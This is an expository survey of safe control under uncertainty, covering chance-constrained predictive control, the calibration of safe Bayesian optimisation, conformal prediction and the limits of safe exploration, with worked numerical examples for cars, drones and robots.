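To guarantee safety over a whole run without knowing how failures at different steps depend on each other, designers divide the permitted risk among the steps. By the *union bound*, or Boole's inequality, the total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each step, whatever the dependence. If the risk is divided equally, a whole-run safety probability of S over N steps requires a probability of 1 − (1 − S)/N at each step, which is 99.92% for 95% over 60 steps. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, object that the per-step figure approaches 100% so fast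 as N grows that the chance constraint effectively becomes a hard one.

The size of the safety margin depends on what the designer knows about the noise. For Gaussian noise, the margin grows slowly as the allowed risk ε shrinks. If the designer knows only the variance, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality requires a margin of √(1/ε − 1) standard deviations, which soon becomes impractical.

| Steps in a run with 95% safety | Risk allowed per step | Margin, Gaussian noise | Margin, only variance known |
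|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6 s.d. | 4.4 s.d. |
| 60 | 0.083% | 3.1 s.d. | 35 s.d. |
| 600 | 0.0083% | 3.8 s.d. | 110 s.d. |

Some of this margin is wasted. If violations always occur together, the 60-step design has a true risk of 0.083%, a sixtieth of the risk the designer would accept.

An equal split also assigns risk to steps where there is no danger. *Risk allocation* instead lets the optimiser choose each step's share of the total risk. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) traces the idea to work by Ono and Williams in 2008. If a car passes close to an obstacle in only 5 of its 60 steps, the optimiser can give each of those 5 almost 1%, which cuts the Gaussian margin there from 3.1 to about 2.3 standard deviations. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still relies on the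 same inequality, so it remains conservative when violations at different steps are correlated.

Model error needs no split at all, because a confidence set like that of Lew and colleagues covers every step at once.

*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) gives an exact alternative for random noise. It adds two binary variables to the state. One records whether the run has been safe so far, and the other equals 1 only at the moment of the first violation. A run has at most one first violation, so the expected sum of the second variable over unlimited time equals the probability of any violation. The chance constraint becomes a limit on an expected sum, which methods for constrained Markov decision processes can handle. The algorithm needs a model of the dynamics and the noise, and the paper tests it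 on a single numerical example.

They also show that unbounded noise can still allow safety forever if it fades as the system settles. Unbounded noise of constant strength does not. In the system x(k+1) = (0.5 + w(k))·x(k), where w is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5, the average of x² halves at every step. By Markov's inequality, the chance that |x(k)| exceeds 1 is at most 0.5ᵏ·x(0)², and these chances sum to at most 2x(0)². The risk that |x| ever exceeds 1 is therefore below 5% if x starts within 0.158 of zero.

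### The risk from the present state

Suppose 100 delivery runs start under a policy that gives each run a 95% chance of finishing safely. Halfway through, gusts have pushed ten of them to the edge of a drop, where their chance of finishing safely is 50%. The other 90 are certain to finish safely. On average, 95 runs succeed, which meets the guarantee, but people near one of the ten now face a 50% chance of failure rather than 5%.

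Wang and Gros prove that, in general, the runs still safe at step k have on average at least probability S of staying safe until the end, but no particular run has a guarantee. An earlier paper, *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010), analyses a related difficulty, in which the best plan under a constraint fixed at the start may no longer be best when the controller solves the problem again from a later state. The original and new plans agree only if the controller tracks more than the state, such as the state's probability distribution.

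Replanning can therefore use up a safety budget unnoticed. To prevent this, Wang and Gros require each new plan's chance of finishing safely from the current state to be at least γ times that of the old plan, where γ is at most 1. The old plan always meets this condition, so the controller always has an allowed plan. The probability that the whole run is safe is then at least the first plan's probability times the product of all the factors γ. If the first plan is 98% safe and the target is 95%, each of 59 updates may reduce the current probability by about 0.05% of its value.

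This guarantee covers the average over many runs, so it does not protect the ten unlucky ones. At the edge of the drop, the controller can accept another plan with only about a 50% chance of staying safe, even if a much safer plan exists.

Filters that keep their planned state instead of resetting it have the same weakness. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) proves its chance constraints only as seen from the initial state. Köhler and Zeilinger (2022), in *Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control using an interpolating initial state constraint*, let the optimiser start each plan anywhere between the old planned state z and the measured state x:

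z₀ = (1 − λ)z + λx, with λ between 0 and 1

Moving the start towards x shrinks the error x − z₀. If the noise is symmetric and most likely near its centre, as Gaussian noise is, a smaller error can only raise the chance of staying in a symmetric tube, so the per-step guarantee still holds.

Starting the plan from the measured state instead of the old planned state can make a violation much less likely. In the one-dimensional system with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 and K = −0.5, suppose the planned state is 0.7, the real state is 0.8 and the next planned state is at its limit of 0.887. If the plan starts from the old planned state, the expected next real state is 0.937 and the chance of exceeding 1 is about 10%. If it starts from the measured state, the chance is about 1%. However, the constraints allow λ = 1 but don't require it, so the optimiser can still choose the riskier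 plan if that plan has a lower objective value. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Initial State and Variance Interpolation* (2023) develops a similar method that partially uses the measurement.

### Confidence bounds that are too narrow

The probabilities above assume that the designer knows the noise distribution. With a learned model, the guarantees also depend on the factor β that turns a Gaussian process's standard deviation σ into an error bound. The most thorough criticism of how engineers choose β concerns *safe Bayesian optimisation*, in which an algorithm tunes a few controller settings on a real machine and must never try a setting whose performance f falls below a threshold h. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt (2015), tries only settings that its error bound shows to be safe.

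Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of had replaced the proven β with a guess, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. SafeMPC's experiments did the same. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues tested this practice on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, drawing 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy measurements from each and giving the Gaussian process the correct kernel. With β = 2, the true function left the error band somewhere in 27% of the datasets on average. The rate varied widely between functions, so a designer who tests the constant on a few examples could easily conclude, wrongly, that it is safe. The test was demanding in one respect, because all the measurements came from a quarter of the range over which the band had to hold.

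They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one such function:

| How the algorithm sets β | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 2,862 |
| Proven formula, norm understated as 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Proven formula, true norm | 0 |

The formula was set for a 1% failure probability, so about 100 failures would have been acceptable. The last row shows that the theory works and that a computable β is not too cautious to use. The middle row is more troubling, because the designer's only error was in a number that nobody knows how to find.

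Measurements cannot provide the upper limit on the true function's norm that safety requires. Without noise, the smallest-norm function through the measurements y has a norm of √(yᵀK⁻¹y), where K holds the kernel values between the measured points. The true function's norm is at least this large, but it could be larger by any amount because the function may dip sharply between two measured points.

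An engineer can often say how fast a quantity can change, but Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, know of no way to turn such physical knowledge into a bound on the function's norm. Choosing a huge bound to be safe makes the error band so wide that exploration stops. The choice of kernel is also a problem, because a function with a finite norm under one length scale can have no finite norm under another.

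Their repair, called LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety argument. It assumes a limit L on how fast f can change and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After measuring y at setting x, it adds every setting x′ for which

y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h

The true value at x is at least y − E, and f can fall by at most L per unit of distance, so f(x′) ≥ h for any x′ within (y − E − h)/L of x. For example, with h = 0, y = 1, E = 0.1 and L = 2, every setting within 0.45 is safe. In LoSBO, the Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe setting to try next, so engineers can tune β without endangering the machine. LoSBO also explored well in simulations, but it lacks SafeOpt's guarantee that exploration will eventually find the best reachable setting.

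LoSBO replaces an assumption that nobody can check with two that an engineer can at least argue for or against: a bound L on how fast f changes and a bound E on the measurement noise. Either bound can still be wrong. If f can in fact change at a rate of 4, a setting 0.3 away may already be unsafe. The algorithm cannot estimate L by trial, because each trial must be shown to be safe before it starts. If the measurement noise is Gaussian, it is unbounded and no finite E holds.

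*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presents an algorithm that instead learns an overestimate of the norm from data, with statistical guarantees. It was safer than SafeOpt in simulation. Measurements alone give only a lower limit on the norm, so such guarantees must also rest on some assumption about which functions are likely. Most recent work still assumes a known bound on the norm, including the work of Prajapat and colleagues and *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a method for robots on unfamiliar ground.

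### Calibration without a norm

*Conformal prediction* sets the width of a predictor's error band from its errors on outcomes it was not trained on. It works with any predictor and needs no norm or noise distribution. With 99 such errors, a 95% band uses the 95th smallest. If a new error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th smallest of the other 99.

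That argument requires *exchangeability*, which means shuffling the old and new errors would not change their joint distribution. The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets, and the true coverage varies between sets according to a known distribution, as *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) notes in applying the method to learned filters. With 99 errors, the typical deviation from 95% is 2.2 percentage points, and one calibration set in 20 gives a band with less than 91% coverage. With 999 errors, the typical deviation falls to 0.7 points.

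The errors a machine makes at consecutive time steps of one run are not exchangeable with those of its next run. In the extreme case, an unknown payload causes the same error at every step of a run and a different error in the next run. An engineer who collects 99 errors from one run has then observed one number 99 times. The next run's error exceeds that number with probability one half, so the "95%" band has 50% coverage.

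Treating each run as a single data point removes the need to split the risk among the steps. The engineer records the largest error in each of 99 runs and uses the 95th smallest of these as the error bound. The bound then holds at every step of a new run with a probability of 95%. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) builds a tube this way, calibrating the whole error trajectory at once. Its theorem limits the chance of any violation over one planning horizon if the controller carries out its original plan. A controller that replans at every step starts a new horizon each time, and Cordiano and colleagues point out that its true risk is hard to determine.

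Learning makes matters worse, because an improved policy visits different states from the one that produced the calibration data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) belongs to a line of work that corrects for this by weighting each old data point by how much more likely it is under the new policy. These weights become unwieldy over long runs. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to choose each of the 60 actions in a run, that run gets a weight of about 300 and can outweigh all the others. According to the paper, the difficulty of evaluating such weights in high-dimensional problems has held back practical use.

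The surroundings can change too. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives traffic density and road visibility as examples, and concludes that a planner cannot simply reuse its old calibration data. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) widens the band in advance to allow for such changes, assuming a limit on how far the new distribution can be from the old. In the simplest version, if no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points, a band calibrated for 98% still covers 95%. This limit is another number the designer has to supply before seeing the new conditions.

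Another response is to correct the band after each error. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines with a learned filter, changes the permitted error rate at each step:

α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the last outcome fell outside the band and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and λ sets the speed of adaptation. Summing the updates over T steps gives an average error rate of α + (α(1) − α(T+1))/(λT). The last term vanishes as T grows, so the average error rate approaches α whatever the environment does, even if the data are not exchangeable.

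A guarantee on the long-run miss rate is weak when a single crash can destroy the machine. With α = λ = 0.05, each miss lowers the permitted miss rate by 0.0475 and each success raises it by 0.0025. The scheme can miss four times in 60 steps, including at the first two. After those two misses, the permitted rate is negative, so the band covers every possible outcome and a planner can no longer certify any action.

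The same tradeoff appears in tuning. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) combines SafeOpt with online conformal prediction and proves that the rate of unsafe trials stays below a chosen level if a weighted form of exchangeability holds. SafeOpt's original guarantee was that, with high probability, no trial would be unsafe. Prajapat and colleagues add that conformal bounds on reachable sets usually become available only after the machine has run. Conformal methods therefore suit a fleet with many similar past runs much better than a new prototype with none.

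### Why the first step needs prior knowledge

Every method that guarantees safety from the first step assumes a safe starting point. Koller and colleagues state that without further assumptions it is impossible in general to design a controller that always satisfies the constraints, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe agree that no algorithm could succeed.

Suppose a machine can safely stay where it is, or move left or right. Moving left destroys it in one possible world, and moving right destroys it in the other. No measurement it can make while standing still distinguishes the two. For any learning algorithm, let q_L and q_R be the probabilities that the machine's first move is to the left or to the right. Their sum, q, is the probability that it ever moves. The machine is destroyed with probability at least q_L in the first world and at least q_R in the second, so in one of the worlds this probability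 is at least q/2.

An algorithm that keeps its risk below δ in both worlds can therefore move with a probability of at most 2δ. For a risk of 1%, it has to stand still forever in at least 98% of runs. If it must move, its risk is at least 50% in one of the worlds. With m directions of which only one is safe, this minimum is 1 − 1/m. More computing power or a better network can't lower these risks, because neither provides the missing information about which direction is safe.

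Prior knowledge helps by excluding one of the possible worlds. For instance, a limit on how fast the dynamics can change rules out a cliff right beside ground the machine has already measured. The initial safe set lets the machine stand still while it measures.

### Safe states that stay out of reach

A controller can obey all its assumptions and still leave most of the safe set unexplored. Consider a drone in a wide corridor, with x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), |x| ≤ 5 and |u| ≤ 0.5. There is no noise, so every position is safe. If every plan must end in the terminal set |x| ≤ 0.2 after N steps, the next position must allow a return in N − 1 steps. The drone can therefore never go beyond

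|x| = 0.2 + 0.5(N − 1)

With a horizon of N = 3, the vehicle is confined to |x| ≤ 1.2, or 24% of the corridor, however long it flies. It needs N = 11 to reach the walls. With an uncertain model, a longer horizon also widens the tube, so a terminal set that grows with experience is the better solution where the designer can justify it.

The definition of a safe return also matters. Shinde and colleagues consider a robot whose movements are partly random, such as a rover that skids on sand. A state counts as safe only if it is harmless in itself, the rover can reach it without risking a skid into danger, and the rover has a guaranteed safe route back to its initial safe set. The last condition excludes even a valley floor where the rover could work safely for years but could not climb back to its starting point.

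A cautious method cannot reach safe settings that are cut off by unsafe ones. If a controller gain is safe between 0 and 1, shakes the machine apart between 1 and 2, and works best between 2 and 3, SafeOpt starting below 1 will never find the best gain. Its theorem guarantees only the best setting that it can reach through safe ones.

### When the machine or its measurements change

Most of the proofs treat the model error as a fixed function. If the machine changes, old data become misleading, and a Gaussian process's uncertainty estimate σ may not reflect this. With fixed hyperparameters, σ depends on where the measurements were taken and not on their values, so new measurements reduce it even when they contradict old ones.

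Suppose a car has measured its deceleration under full braking 100 times on a dry road, at 6 m/s², and then 10 times in rain, at 4 m/s². The model's estimate is close to the 5.8 m/s² average, and σ is smaller than before the rain. At 20 m/s, the model predicts a stopping distance of about 34 m. If the car brakes at that distance from a wall in the rain, it hits the wall at 40 km/h. Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor hit the ground for a similar reason when the researchers switched on a fan.

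*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to anticipate such changes by forecasting the driving conditions and planning for a range of conditions around the forecast. The guarantee depends on how well calibrated the forecasts are and covers a fixed number of steps. Over longer runs, the union bound adds the risks of successive blocks, so a 1% risk per ten-step block gives an upper bound of 60% on the total risk after 600 steps.

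Errors in measuring the state cause similar failures. SafeMPC's proof and the method of Shinde and colleagues both assume that the controller knows the state exactly. If the car's speedometer reads 5% low, 20 m/s appears as 19 m/s. With brakes that deliver 6 m/s², the controller then computes a stopping distance of 30.1 m instead of 33.3 m. The car brakes 3.2 m too late and hits the wall at 22 km/h, even though the controller's model of the brakes is perfect.

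A common remedy is a Kalman filter, which combines a model's prediction with noisy measurements to estimate the state. *Output Feedback Stochastic MPC with Hard Input Constraints* (2023) plans from such an estimate but guarantees only a weaker form of recursive feasibility: if a plan exists now, one exists at the next step with probability at least 1 − p. With p = 1%, the guaranteed probability of still having a plan after 60 steps falls to about 55%. A standard Kalman filter also assumes that measurement errors average out to zero, so a speedometer that always reads low violates this assumption.

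### Answers that come too late

A predictive filter must solve an optimisation problem before each deadline. Suppose the same car, with accurate sensors, is coasting at 20 m/s and has just reached the last point where braking can stop it before the wall. The solver takes half a second longer than usual, and the software holds the previous input until it finishes. The car therefore coasts another 10 m before braking and hits the wall at 39 km/h.

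The remedy is to follow the stored plan, as SafeMPC does when it finds no new one, instead of repeating the last input. But the stored plan and the backup controller must run on hardware that keeps working when the optimiser stalls. They must also start on time, which they can't do if they wait for the solver to report failure.

### Constraints that leave out the harm

A controller can meet its constraints and still cause damage that they don't cover. Shinde and colleagues point out that most work on safe control defines safety as avoiding collisions, which makes no sense for a household robot that has to push unknown objects aside in a cupboard. If the constraint covers only the arm's distance from the shelf, a plan that sweeps a glass jar onto the floor can still satisfy it.

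Minimising cost can also make a controller fail more often than necessary when it could exceed the required success rate. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) study controllers that minimise the average cost of all runs, including failed ones, under a chance constraint on the whole run. In their smallest example, the controller makes one decision: doing nothing costs 0 and always fails, while trying costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required success rate is 25%, the optimal policy randomly chooses to try in half of all runs. Always trying would double the success rate to 50%, but would also double the average cost from 0.5 to 1.

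In a larger simulation, a delivery robot had to reach its target safely with a probability of at least 60% while saving energy. The standard policy sometimes abandoned the delivery because doing so used little battery. Otherwise, it took a long, safe route.

Schmid and colleagues change the objective so that only safe runs count towards the cost. Over 1,000 simulations, the average cost of a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7. The change removes the reward for failing but does not by itself favour more safety than the constraint demands. In the one-decision example, always trying and tossing a coin are equally good under the new objective. The new objective is also suitable only when failure makes the cost of the run irrelevant. When a building is slightly too warm for an afternoon, the energy bill still matters, and the owner may want to trade some comfort for a lower bill.
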